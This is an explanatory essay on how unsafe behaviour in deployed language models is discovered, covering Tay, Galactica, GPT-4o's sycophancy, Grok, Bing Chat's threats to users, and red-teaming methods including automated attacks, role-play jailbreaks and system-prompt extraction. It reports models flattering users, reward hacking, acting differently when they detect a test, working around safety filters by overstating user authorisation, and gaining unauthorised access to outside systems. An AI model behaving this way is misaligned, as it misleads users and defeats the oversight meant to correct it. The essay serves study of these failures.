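# How Unsafe Behaviour in Deployed Language Models Is Discovered, and What It Shows About Alignment

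## What unsafe behaviour is and the ways it comes to light

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot, ChatGPT, after good results in its own tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and that the company began to withdraw it within days. This fault is usually called sycophancy, which means pleasing or agreeing with the user at the expense of truth or the user's good.

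A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. A chatbot is a product that a developer builds around such a model. Developers test their models before deployment, which means putting a model to real use, whether by the public or by the developer's own staff, but some of the worst behaviour has come to light only afterwards. These discoveries raise questions about alignment, the degree to which a model's behaviour, and whatever drives it, matches what its developers and users intend. Misalignment is behaviour or aims that depart from those intentions without anyone having asked for it. A model that writes malware because a user tricked it has misbehaved, but this is not misalignment under that definition, because the user asked for the malware.

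### How a chatbot is made, and where faults enter

Developers first pre-train a neural network on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text, including false and vile text, because its training material contained both. Developers filter the material beforehand, but the model can still produce the kinds of text that the filters miss.

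Post-training follows this first large-scale training on text and shapes a model's manner and conduct. For ChatGPT, OpenAI begins by training the base model on ideal responses written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt. Each response receives several scores, called reward signals, and training adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI combines signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response, among others, and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

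Every reward signal only approximates what its designers want, and many faults come from the difference. Users' ratings sometimes favour the more agreeable answer, so a model that learns from them can become sycophantic. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the score's designers did not want, and models do this in tests as well as in training. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had to speed up a program. The model did an unusual amount of the work outside the function that the test measured.

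Many current models also learn to write a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before an answer or action. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' conduct, users do not see this text, except perhaps as a summary, partly because it may contain material that would break the rules.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. A few lines there can change a chatbot's behaviour without any change to the model, and outsiders can seldom check which of the two caused a failure. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI blamed the system prompt and said the underlying model was not at fault. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* questions that explanation because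 Grok 4's written reasoning showed searches for Musk's own posts on contested subjects, a habit that xAI itself intended to correct in the model.

A deployed model may also have tools and memory. A tool is a program that the model can call, for instance to search the web, run code or send an email. An agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Memory carries information from a user's earlier conversations into later ones. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) warn that a safe model can become dangerous once a developer connects it to code execution or payments, or puts it behind an interface that keeps people talking. They cite surveys of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which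 covered only the model and not the setting in which it is used.

A model and the product around it can therefore fail separately. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with filters, web access and a chat window. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and only Fable has the strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In March and April 2026, Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, became forgetful and less capable. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to a lower default setting for reasoning effort, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that limited the length of answers. These changes did not affect customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming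 interface.

When tests of Claude Mythos 5 found problems in areas including child safety, Anthropic mostly addressed them by rewriting the system prompt on its website, claude.ai, and left fixing the model itself to later training. Companies that build their own products on the model have to supply their own instructions.

### Three kinds of unsafe behaviour

A convenient way to sort the failures is by what the user wanted. Harmful help is assistance that a user seeks to do damage, such as instructions for a weapon. Unsought harm is harm to a user who was not seeking any, as when someone asks about a medicine and gets a dangerous dose, or confides a delusion and the model agrees. Unrequested action is something a model does, usually as an agent, that nobody asked for and that its instructions may forbid, such as bypassing a guardrail to delete files.

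Developers use slightly different categories for unsafe behaviour. OpenAI distinguishes harmful instructions, execution errors and misaligned goals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) separates misuse, mistakes and misalignment, and adds structural risks, which arise among many people and systems with no single one at fault. The two schemes classify accidents differently. If an assistant is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes every file on it, OpenAI counts this as a misaligned goal. Shah and colleagues reserve misalignment for harm that a system causes knowingly, in a very broad sense of knowing, so a plain misunderstanding would probably count as a mistake.

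When a model helps with a harmful request, this mainly shows that its refusals, or the filters around it, are weak against misuse. It reveals little about what the model does when nobody is pushing it. A model can be dangerous because it faithfully follows its user's intentions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. But resistance to misuse is also partly a matter of alignment, because the developer intended the model to refuse, and a model that complies with a harmful request made without any tricks has not learned this well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the model, has separate chapters on harmful requests, malicious use of agents and alignment, but the alignment chapter also covers readiness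 to cooperate with misuse.

When a model causes harm that nobody sought, whether this counts as misalignment depends on the cause. A wrong dose that comes from missing knowledge is evidence about capability. Sycophantic errors are biased towards what the user would like to hear, and training produced that bias against the developer's wishes. This is misalignment, whether or not anything inside the model resembles an aim.

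Unrequested actions bear most directly on alignment, once simpler explanations have been ruled out. The operator may have set the task badly, or the agent may have followed instructions that a stranger hid in a web page (prompt injection). *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that is told to reduce cancellations, finds that guilt-laden messages work, and ends up harassing customers. The operator set that goal, and the agent chose only the means. In a milder, real example, monitoring inside Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. The company concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. If so, the episodes show a model that gives too little weight to limits, which is a form of misalignment,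 but they are not evidence of a hidden plan.

### Who finds it, and what they can see

An evaluation is a test with fixed inputs and a scoring rule, which developers or outside testers run to predict how a model will behave. Before any customer uses the model, testers can put the same questions to two versions and compare their scores, and the developer's staff can read the chain of thought. An evaluation cannot reveal behaviour that its designers did not think to test for. A model can also score well and still have a fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

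Evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested, is another reason to doubt test results. In one environment built to tempt models into cheating, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after a line was added saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. This was a quick experiment on one environment, and peralice calls it tentative, but a drop that large would make test scores a poor guide to behaviour in real use. Some developers have turned to deployment simulation, in which they replay past real conversations with an unreleased model to see how it would respond. This gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

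Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or by other models, for inputs that make a model misbehave. The searchers may be company staff, hired specialists or independent academics. Because they can adapt to the model, they find worst cases that a fixed test would miss. They learn little about how often ordinary users would meet those cases, and a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is safe, especially when the team had limited time or access. Much red-teaming of chatbots looks for a single message that draws out forbidden content, but Wang and colleagues point out that models hardened against such messages remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over several turns. A red team that plays the part of an attacker is also likely to miss unsought harm, which occurs without any attack by the user.

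In an A/B test, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their average ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. These averages can miss harmful behaviour that users like. The users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o, for example, liked it. Small trials can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a trial of 10,000, but would occur around ten times a day in a product with a million daily conversations. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that emotional dependence and the loss of skills build up over months of use. A trial of a few days cannot show them. Trials among staff can miss problems because staff may not be using what customers get. At Anthropic, an unrelated experiment and a change to the display hid the Claude Code bug from the people looking for it.

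Monitoring means checking a model's conversations and actions in real use for signs of misbehaviour. Only the developer or the company running the product can do it at scale. It gives the fullest view of any method, because it can cover whole conversations, tool calls and the chain of thought, and can count how often something happens. It does not cover models that people download and run privately, or what users do after a conversation ends. It can also miss incidents if the search leaves out relevant transcripts. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 stored transcripts and in July 2026 disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then widened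 the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Those were mostly records of tests and training, but searches of real-use logs can miss incidents in the same way. *The Watchtower Imperative* reports that fewer than half of companies that deploy AI actively monitor their systems for accuracy, drift and misuse, and that only 9% of small firms do.

Users see how the model handles their own affairs for as long as they use it. But each sees only a few conversations, normally without the system prompt or the full reasoning, and cannot easily tell a pattern from an accident. Anthropic at first found the complaints about Claude Code hard to distinguish from normal feedback, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problem. Engineers eventually traced the causes using specific examples they could reproduce. Journalists can collect such complaints and press a company for an answer, but news favours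 incidents that are novel, emotive or measurably harmful, as *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) observes, and public databases of AI incidents draw heavily on news. That study instead examined more than 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on X, and identified 698 incidents in which a system appeared to act against its user's or developer's intentions, or to conceal something. This count cannot give a rate, because nobody knows how many similar conversations went unposted. Bystanders can see even less than users. If an agent overwhelms someone else's website, the website's owner can see the traffic, but nothing in it identifies the agent's operator, as *Who Owns This Agent?* stresses.

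Courts and regulators are usually the last to learn of unsafe behaviour, but they can use legal powers to obtain internal test results and messages that no user or journalist would get, which can show what a company knew before release. Legislators sometimes request information without compelling it. After Grok's failures in May and July 2025, US lawmakers wrote to xAI to ask whether its evaluations before those updates had given any warning signs (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025, from Senator Hickenlooper's office). Officials rarely see a failure while it is happening. Shaffer Shane and colleagues object that the European Union's AI Act allows between 2 and 15 days for reporting a serious incident, whereas an emergency response may need the information within hours. A lawsuit needs an identifiable harm and someone to hold responsible, and both are hard to establish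 when the model's developer, the application's builder and the user each contributed to the outcome.

When a failure is found matters for judging alignment. A failure that testers find before release is evidence about the model, while one found later is also evidence about the tests that missed it, which have probably missed other failures too. A clean record is therefore only as informative as the search behind it, and a developer who searches thoroughly may publish more failures than a rival with worse models. Developers who practise iterative deployment release models in steps so that failures at one step inform the next, and they count on learning from both kinds of evidence.

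Trial and error works only if people can recover from the failures, and Shah and colleagues argue that developers cannot wait for severe harms to happen before deciding how to prevent them. People still disagree about whether trial and error is enough to achieve alignment, or whether alignment must succeed on the first critical try, meaning the first time anyone runs a model that could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe if it were misaligned.

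## 2016 to 2022: early public failures and the start of red-teaming

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and suspended it within 16 hours, after it posted many racist and sexist messages. Its designers wanted it to talk like a teenage girl online, and trained it on anonymised public data and lines by professional comedians. After its release, it kept learning from the people who talked to it. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) recounts that, a few hours after the launch, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with abuse. These users exploited a function that made Tay repeat whatever they told it to.

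Tay generated some of its offensive posts itself instead of repeating what users told it to say. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) describes how Tay made an obscene remark about Taylor Swift after the reporter did little more than doubt the bot's abilities. Neither user had sought a harmful answer, unlike those who misused the repeat feature to make Tay post slurs.

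Microsoft had tested Tay before the launch. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised and described filters, user studies and stress tests. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The filters were evident in Tay's canned answers about some sensitive subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police. A test for the repeating function would have been easy to write if anyone had thought of it. The behaviour Tay learned from its attackers was harder to catch in advance, because it did not exist until they supplied the material. Microsoft's next chatbot, Zo, broke off conversations about politics and religion, which must have cut off a good deal of harmless talk as well.

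On 17 November 2022, Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica, its language model for scientists, after three days. The model's training data included 48 million scientific papers, and Meta advertised it for tasks such as summarising literature and writing encyclopedia articles. Academics had found that it cited non-existent papers by real authors, according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible*. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, report that when they asked it about their own fields, it used the right vocabulary but got the details wrong. They also show articles it generated on the benefits of antisemitism and of eating crushed glass.

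Galactica had done better than its rivals in tests for bias and toxicity. One of these, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences, so an unbiased model would score 50%. *Galactica* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, reports a score of 60.5%, against 67.2% for a version of GPT-3 and 69.5% for OPT, an earlier Meta model. The toxicity test used 5,000 opening passages and scored continuations of only 20 tokens, or about 15 words. Neither test resembles a request for a whole article on an absurd premise. In a test of truthfulness, the largest Galactica model chose the true answer to only 26% of 817 questions, which gave some warning even though OPT scored lower, at 21%. The paper says that the absolute level was low and that a way to verify outputs is critical for any production use, so the developers knew about the main weakness before users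 encountered it.

A year later, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* that Galactica was a research project but people had expected a product, and that Meta had probably misjudged those expectations. For its next model, Llama, Meta made researchers apply for access. Someone leaked the model on 4chan about a week after its release.

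### GPT-3 and release in stages

OpenAI had released GPT-3, the text model that preceded ChatGPT, more slowly. From June 2020 it let selected developers use the model over the internet but kept the model on its own servers. The company reviewed customers' plans, limited how much text they could generate, and tested new uses in small pilots before allowing them widely. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what the company learned in the first two years.

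OpenAI had worried most about influence operations, organised campaigns that spread misleading political content. Past campaigns had relied on people writing long texts by hand, so the company capped the length of GPT-3's output. A pilot study then showed that such caps had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. The company came to believe that short posts that amplify misleading material might be the greater risk.

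OpenAI caught hundreds of people and groups misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Some were advertising dubious medical products, and others were role-playing racist fantasies. The company had either not foreseen these uses or not expected them to be so common. Academic benchmarks were of limited help. Some measured a single narrow bias, others grouped many kinds of harm under "toxicity", and many used multiple-choice questions or prompts unlike those that customers wrote. They also left out kinds of output, such as erotic content, that in practice accompanied misuse.

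OpenAI concluded that no single safeguard was enough and that a developer should learn what it can at small scale before each larger release. It opened GPT-3 to everyone in supported countries only after it became confident that it could detect misuse. The account is good evidence that even a company that had studied misuse for years predicted it badly. It is weaker evidence that releasing the model in stages reduced harm, because OpenAI published no misuse rates and had no hands-off release of the same model for comparison. The "hundreds" also include only those OpenAI detected, using a system it first built around the misuse it expected. Nearly all of the account concerns what people did with GPT-3, so it has little bearing on misalignment.

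### Using one model to attack another

Red-teaming offered a way to find some of these failures before the public did. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to military war games, where a team played the enemy to expose weak points in a plan, and describes its later spread to computer security. Researchers first red-teamed language models by writing hostile questions by hand, which was slow and expensive.

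Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, automated the work at DeepMind, citing Tay as the sort of failure they hoped to prevent. Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A written prompt gave Gopher the role of a chatbot. The method runs as follows:

1. A second copy of Gopher, the question writer, receives the words "List of questions to ask someone" and continues the list.
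2. The target chatbot answers each question.
3. A classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise offensive replies, gives each answer a probability *r* of being offensive.
4. The researchers use these scores to steer the question writer towards questions that make the target fail.

Without steering, the question writer produced 500,000 different questions, most of them ordinary small talk. The classifier labelled 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive.

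Perez and colleagues then tried three ways of steering the question writer. The simplest put five earlier questions into its prompt as examples, choosing each with a probability proportional to *e*^(*r*/0.1), where *r* is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer was offensive. A question whose answer scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose answer scored 0.1. The second trained the question writer further on questions that had already drawn offensive answers. The third and most aggressive used reinforcement learning, with a reward of −log(1 − *r*), which rises steeply as *r* approaches 1.

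Reinforcement learning tends to settle on whatever earns the reward, so the researchers added a penalty for drifting from the original question-writing model. Training minimised α × (drift penalty) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss). At α = 0.3, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions exploited the same weakness, using the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. At α = 0.4, the questions were about as difficult and as varied as a set written by paid human adversaries.

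The researchers also looked for other failures, and each needed its own detector:

| Failure | How the researchers detected it | Replies found |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Trained classifier | 18,444 of 500,000 |
| Text copied from the training data | Match of 13 consecutive words | 1,709 of 500,000 |
| Phone numbers | Search for the pattern of a number | 3,206 of 100,000 |
| Email addresses | Search for the pattern of an address | 11,683 of 100,000 |

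Many of the phone numbers and addresses were invented, but some belonged to real people, and the chatbot sometimes gave a hospital's number as its own. In another experiment, the question writer listed 10,000 groups of people, and the researchers compared how offensively the chatbot discussed them. It was more offensive about white men than about Sufi Muslims, probably because its prompt favoured minority groups. In longer conversations, one offensive reply made the next more likely, an effect that single-question tests cannot detect.

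Some findings suggested a direct repair. For instance, a joke about dyslexic people occurred 546 times in the training data, and the developer could delete it from there. The automated search also found phrases that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the human-written set.

Perez and colleagues do not present the method as exhaustive. The model that writes the questions has biases, and its questions will miss some subjects. A classifier may miss harmful replies or flag harmless ones. A search that finds no harmful replies is evidence of low risk only for questions like those it tried, and an outside attacker needs to find only one that works.

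### Paying people to attack

Anthropic relied on people instead. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States, although about 50 of them made about 80% of the attacks. Each worker held a short conversation with an assistant and tried to make it say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At every turn the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

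The assistants came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and in four types. The plain model had no safety measure. The prompted model's input began with 14 example conversations in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless. The rejection-sampling model generated 16 replies and showed only the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. The last type was trained through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to produce replies that the same scoring model rated highly. The scoring model had been trained on the workers' choices between pairs of replies.

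Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew larger, and the other three types showed no clear trend. The rejection sampling models resisted attack best overall, though largely by giving evasive answers. The prompted models did no better than the plain ones. This surprised the researchers, because the same kind of prompt had reduced toxicity in their earlier tests with fixed inputs. They suggest that those inputs were less adversarial than a live attacker, in which case the earlier tests overstated how well the prompt worked as a safeguard.

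The RLHF models' improvement with size appears in their harmlessness scores, the same scores that RLHF had trained them to raise. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size. People also disagreed about what counted as success. When three reviewers re-rated samples of the conversations, agreement among them and the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. RLHF probably made the larger models safer against these attackers, but the size of the gain is uncertain, and even the safest models produced some harmful replies.

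### Why a search misses what it cannot recognise

A red team may overlook a failure because nobody tries the input that would cause it. The models in Ganguli and colleagues' experiment had learned some programming, but the researchers saw no attacks that asked for malicious code. Anthropic staff found that the RLHF model would write vile text if asked to enter "4chan mode", a kind of role-play attack missing from the workers' data. ChatGPT users would soon try similar attacks for fun. Using more attackers, or more varied ones, can reduce the number of failures missed this way.

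Automated searches help less with failures that appear in the answers but go unrecognised. Perez and colleagues note that a hate speech classifier will not detect misinformation. Such a classifier would have been unlikely to flag a polite Galactica summary that cited a non-existent paper. Asking half a million questions does not solve this, because the same definition of failure applies to every answer. Letting the model that wrote the questions propose groups of people widened the search, but the researchers still had to decide beforehand to measure offensiveness by group.

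Human judges can also fail to recognise harmful answers. Some of the workers who red-teamed Anthropic's models asked for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, and the researchers lacked the knowledge of weapons and chemistry to tell how dangerous the answers were. Someone looking for insults would also be unlikely to report the kind of flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update in 2025.

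### Red-teaming in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 red-teaming was becoming standard practice in companies, governments and universities, and the European Union had written it into its AI Act. Large developers now use both people and models to do it. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how the company runs a campaign with outsiders. Staff first decide which risks matter most, then recruit people with relevant expertise, who may refine or widen those priorities. OpenAI also chooses which version of the model they test. Testing an early version without safeguards can reveal dangerous abilities, but not weaknesses in the finished safeguards. Afterwards, OpenAI turns useful findings into automated evaluations that it can repeat on later models.

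The automated part still resembles the DeepMind method but adds a remedy for the "invisible" problem. One model suggests forbidden goals, such as getting advice on stealing a car, and another learns to trick the target model into meeting them. The attacking model earns extra reward for attacks that differ from its earlier ones. OpenAI warns that the results describe a model at only one moment, and that judging them takes more expertise as models improve. Since 2025, Wang and colleagues, among others, have called for red-teaming the whole product, including its tools, over many turns of conversation.

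Critics say that red-teaming can become security theatre, which reassures the public without testing much. The developer usually chooses the testers, the version and the harms, and can advertise the exercise regardless of what it covered. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners and, without dismissing the method, argue that it tends to cover "narrow slices of AI risk", meaning harms that are easy to measure, that matter for regulatory compliance, or that have already caused public controversy. Most of the attack collections that testers reuse are in English and come from institutions in rich countries. Anthropic's 2022 collection is still widely used, so the judgements of a few hundred Americans still influence what counts as harm.

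Publishing more detail would help outsiders judge, but Ganguli and colleagues noted in 2022 that most organisations have strong reasons to keep their findings private. The findings can embarrass a company, and attackers can learn from them.

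## 2022 and 2023: ChatGPT, Bing Chat and discovery by users

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks after Meta withdrew Galactica. Anyone could type requests to a capable model in ordinary language, and users soon posted screenshots of it answering requests it was supposed to refuse. Getting a model past its restrictions became known as jailbreaking, a word borrowed from the hobby of unlocking phones.

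*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews conducted in December 2022 and January 2023 with 28 people who had tried to make language models misbehave. Some were security testers or researchers at companies such as Google and Microsoft. Others were artists or students, and one kept the inventory at a cannabis farm. Most did it for fun. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result. Some had more serious motives. One participant thought that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was giving people the impression that such models were under control, and wanted to show that they "will break down immediately" against a clever opponent.

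None of the participants appeared to want to commit a crime, but the researchers had recruited people who discussed their attempts online, and then others whom those people recommended. Someone who wanted ChatGPT's help with fraud would have had little reason to post about it or agree to an interview. The study therefore describes the public search for failures better than misuse.

The participants worked by hand, rewording a request until one version worked, and didn't need to know how to program. They borrowed one another's prompts from Twitter, Reddit and private chat groups. Inie and colleagues cite another team that collected 78 jailbreaking prompts from one website and sorted them into ten patterns. The prompts consistently bypassed ChatGPT's restrictions in 40 different scenarios. Professional red teams also learned from the hobbyists. A member of one recalled that the team had begun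 with an academic framework for attacking models, then started over and did what Twitter users were doing.

Most participants kept no systematic record of what they tried, and the community's knowledge was scattered across screenshots. This kind of search can find many failures, but it doesn't show which inputs remain untested. The participants also disagreed about which failures mattered. One argued that an offensive reply after twenty turns of goading would hardly shock the user who had provoked it, but that a leak of private information after twenty turns would still be serious.

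OpenAI acted on what users found. Mollman (2023), in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft*, reports that users had shared answers they considered politically biased or offensive, and that in December the company revised its guidelines for the reviewers whose judgements shape the model in post-training. Most jailbreaks, though, were evidence mainly about ChatGPT's refusals, because the user had worked to obtain harmful help.

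### Bing Chat in February 2023

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, that included a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. The company planned to admit millions of people from a waiting list over the following weeks, partly to gather feedback (Microsoft, 2023).

Microsoft had tested the chatbot with a method much like DeepMind's. Sarah Bird, who led its engineering work on responsible AI, said at the launch that a model had played a hostile user in thousands of simulated conversations. A model then labelled the results according to guidelines normally used by expert linguists. Bird's main example of a danger was a request for help planning an attack on a school.

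*Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) lists a press report of 10 February 2023 that people had tricked the chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions. One of them was Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, who obtained what looked like its rules and its code name, Sydney, according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*. In a later conversation, the chatbot, which could search the web, found von Hagen's post about the rules, called von Hagen a potential threat and wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you".

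By 14 February 2023, Bing Chat's hostility was in the news. *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) was among the early reports. In one exchange, collected in *AI #1* (thezvi), a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing nearby. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone had a virus, and scolded the user for bad behaviour.

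That evening the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to the chatbot for two hours. Two days later he published *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) with a full transcript. Roose asked about the chatbot's "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people repress, and urged it to be as unfiltered as possible. It replied that such a self would want to be free, powerful and alive. When Roose pressed for details, it listed destructive acts such as stealing nuclear codes, and a safety filter deleted the message. After about an hour it said that its name was Sydney and that it loved Roose, then insisted that he was unhappily married. Roose changed the subject to buying a rake, and the chatbot gave sensible advice before it began talking about love again.

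Roose had asked for the dark fantasies, so they are poor evidence of what the chatbot would do unprompted. It is less clear whether he prompted the declaration of love. As thezvi points out, he had told the chatbot that they were friends and asked for a secret it had never told anyone. But nothing in the transcript invited it to continue for most of an hour after he objected, which was a harm, or at least a nuisance, that he had not sought.

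### Microsoft's explanation and its limits on conversations

Microsoft responded on 15 February with *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week. It reported that users had given 71% of the AI-generated answers a "thumbs up", but that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft's explanation was that a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to reflect the tone in which people addressed it. The company added that this took a lot of prompting and that most users would never see it.

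Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, gave a more specific account on Twitter. The system marked which words came from the user and which from the chatbot, but in long conversations the model confused the two. It then continued the pattern of the text, so an argument led to more argument, and sometimes it predicted the user's next message instead of answering. Parakhin wrote that most conversations lasted one to three turns and that the team had only recently discovered the problem in longer ones. Before release, Microsoft had also used the model to simulate a user attacking it, but Parakhin conceded that this simulated user was less creative than real people and "very nice by default".

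Within days Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft said that the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Users disliked the limits. In a poll Parakhin held, none of the 64 respondents voted to keep them unchanged.

The cap made a conversation like Roose's impossible, but it does not prove that length was the cause, because Microsoft changed other things at about the same time. By late February, for example, the chatbot ended the conversation when anyone asked about its feelings or about Sydney. Some conversations also turned hostile without a long build-up. A search result seems to have set off the threat to von Hagen, and another user reported that the chatbot became defensive when asked a harmless question about pictures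 made from text characters. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, called it "disingenuous" of Microsoft to treat the failures as only a matter of tone. Length probably made the behaviour worse, as it did in some of ChatGPT's failures in 2025.

### The complaint from India

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". A user in India had already reported such behaviour on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release, in a complaint on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called "Sidney". *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes how the user compared the chatbot with a robot named Sophia and then threatened to report its behaviour. The chatbot replied that nobody would listen and that the user was "irrelevant and doomed". *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*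 (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply, in which the chatbot called itself "perfect and superior" and beyond the user's feedback.

Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies were genuine. Microsoft did not comment on the exchange, but confirmed that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020. The date of the complaint also suggests that it was genuine, because the code name became widely known only in February 2023 and a hoaxer writing in November would have needed inside knowledge of the test. The forum has since closed, but an archived copy of the thread survives.

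Parakhin at first wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that he later acknowledged missing some cases. The customer service representative who answered on the forum had not understood the complaint and asked whether it was an issue with Bing. Another user there had written that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely.

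Scott was therefore right that ordinary use could reveal behaviour that Microsoft's own tests had missed. But a small trial had already revealed it before the much larger preview, and the report never reached anyone who recognised its importance. Releasing a model in stages helps only if the developer reads the reports from each stage.

### Why Bing Chat behaved this way

ChatGPT also made things up, but it rarely threatened anyone unless a user tried to make it. Observers wanted to know why Bing Chat, which was also built on OpenAI's technology, was so much more hostile. Microsoft published little about Bing Chat's training, so observers had to base their explanations on its behaviour and the order of events.

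Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, proposed that Microsoft had skipped most or all of the RLHF (training on human ratings) that made ChatGPT polite. In a comment that thezvi reprinted, Branwen reasoned that Microsoft was rushing to release Bing Chat before Google's chatbot. RLHF is slow and difficult to set up, whereas fine-tuning on sample dialogues is much easier. Branwen guessed that Bing Chat was an early GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT, fine-tuned on such dialogues.

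The two methods should produce different failures. Fine-tuning on examples teaches a model to imitate them. If a conversation turns strange, the strange replies become part of the text that the model continues, and each makes the next more likely. RLHF lowers the probability of replies that raters dislike, so a model trained with it tends to return to its usual manner. Bing Chat drifted further and further in long conversations, as Branwen's account would predict. It also repeated sentence patterns, which is common in models without RLHF and which human raters tend to mark down.

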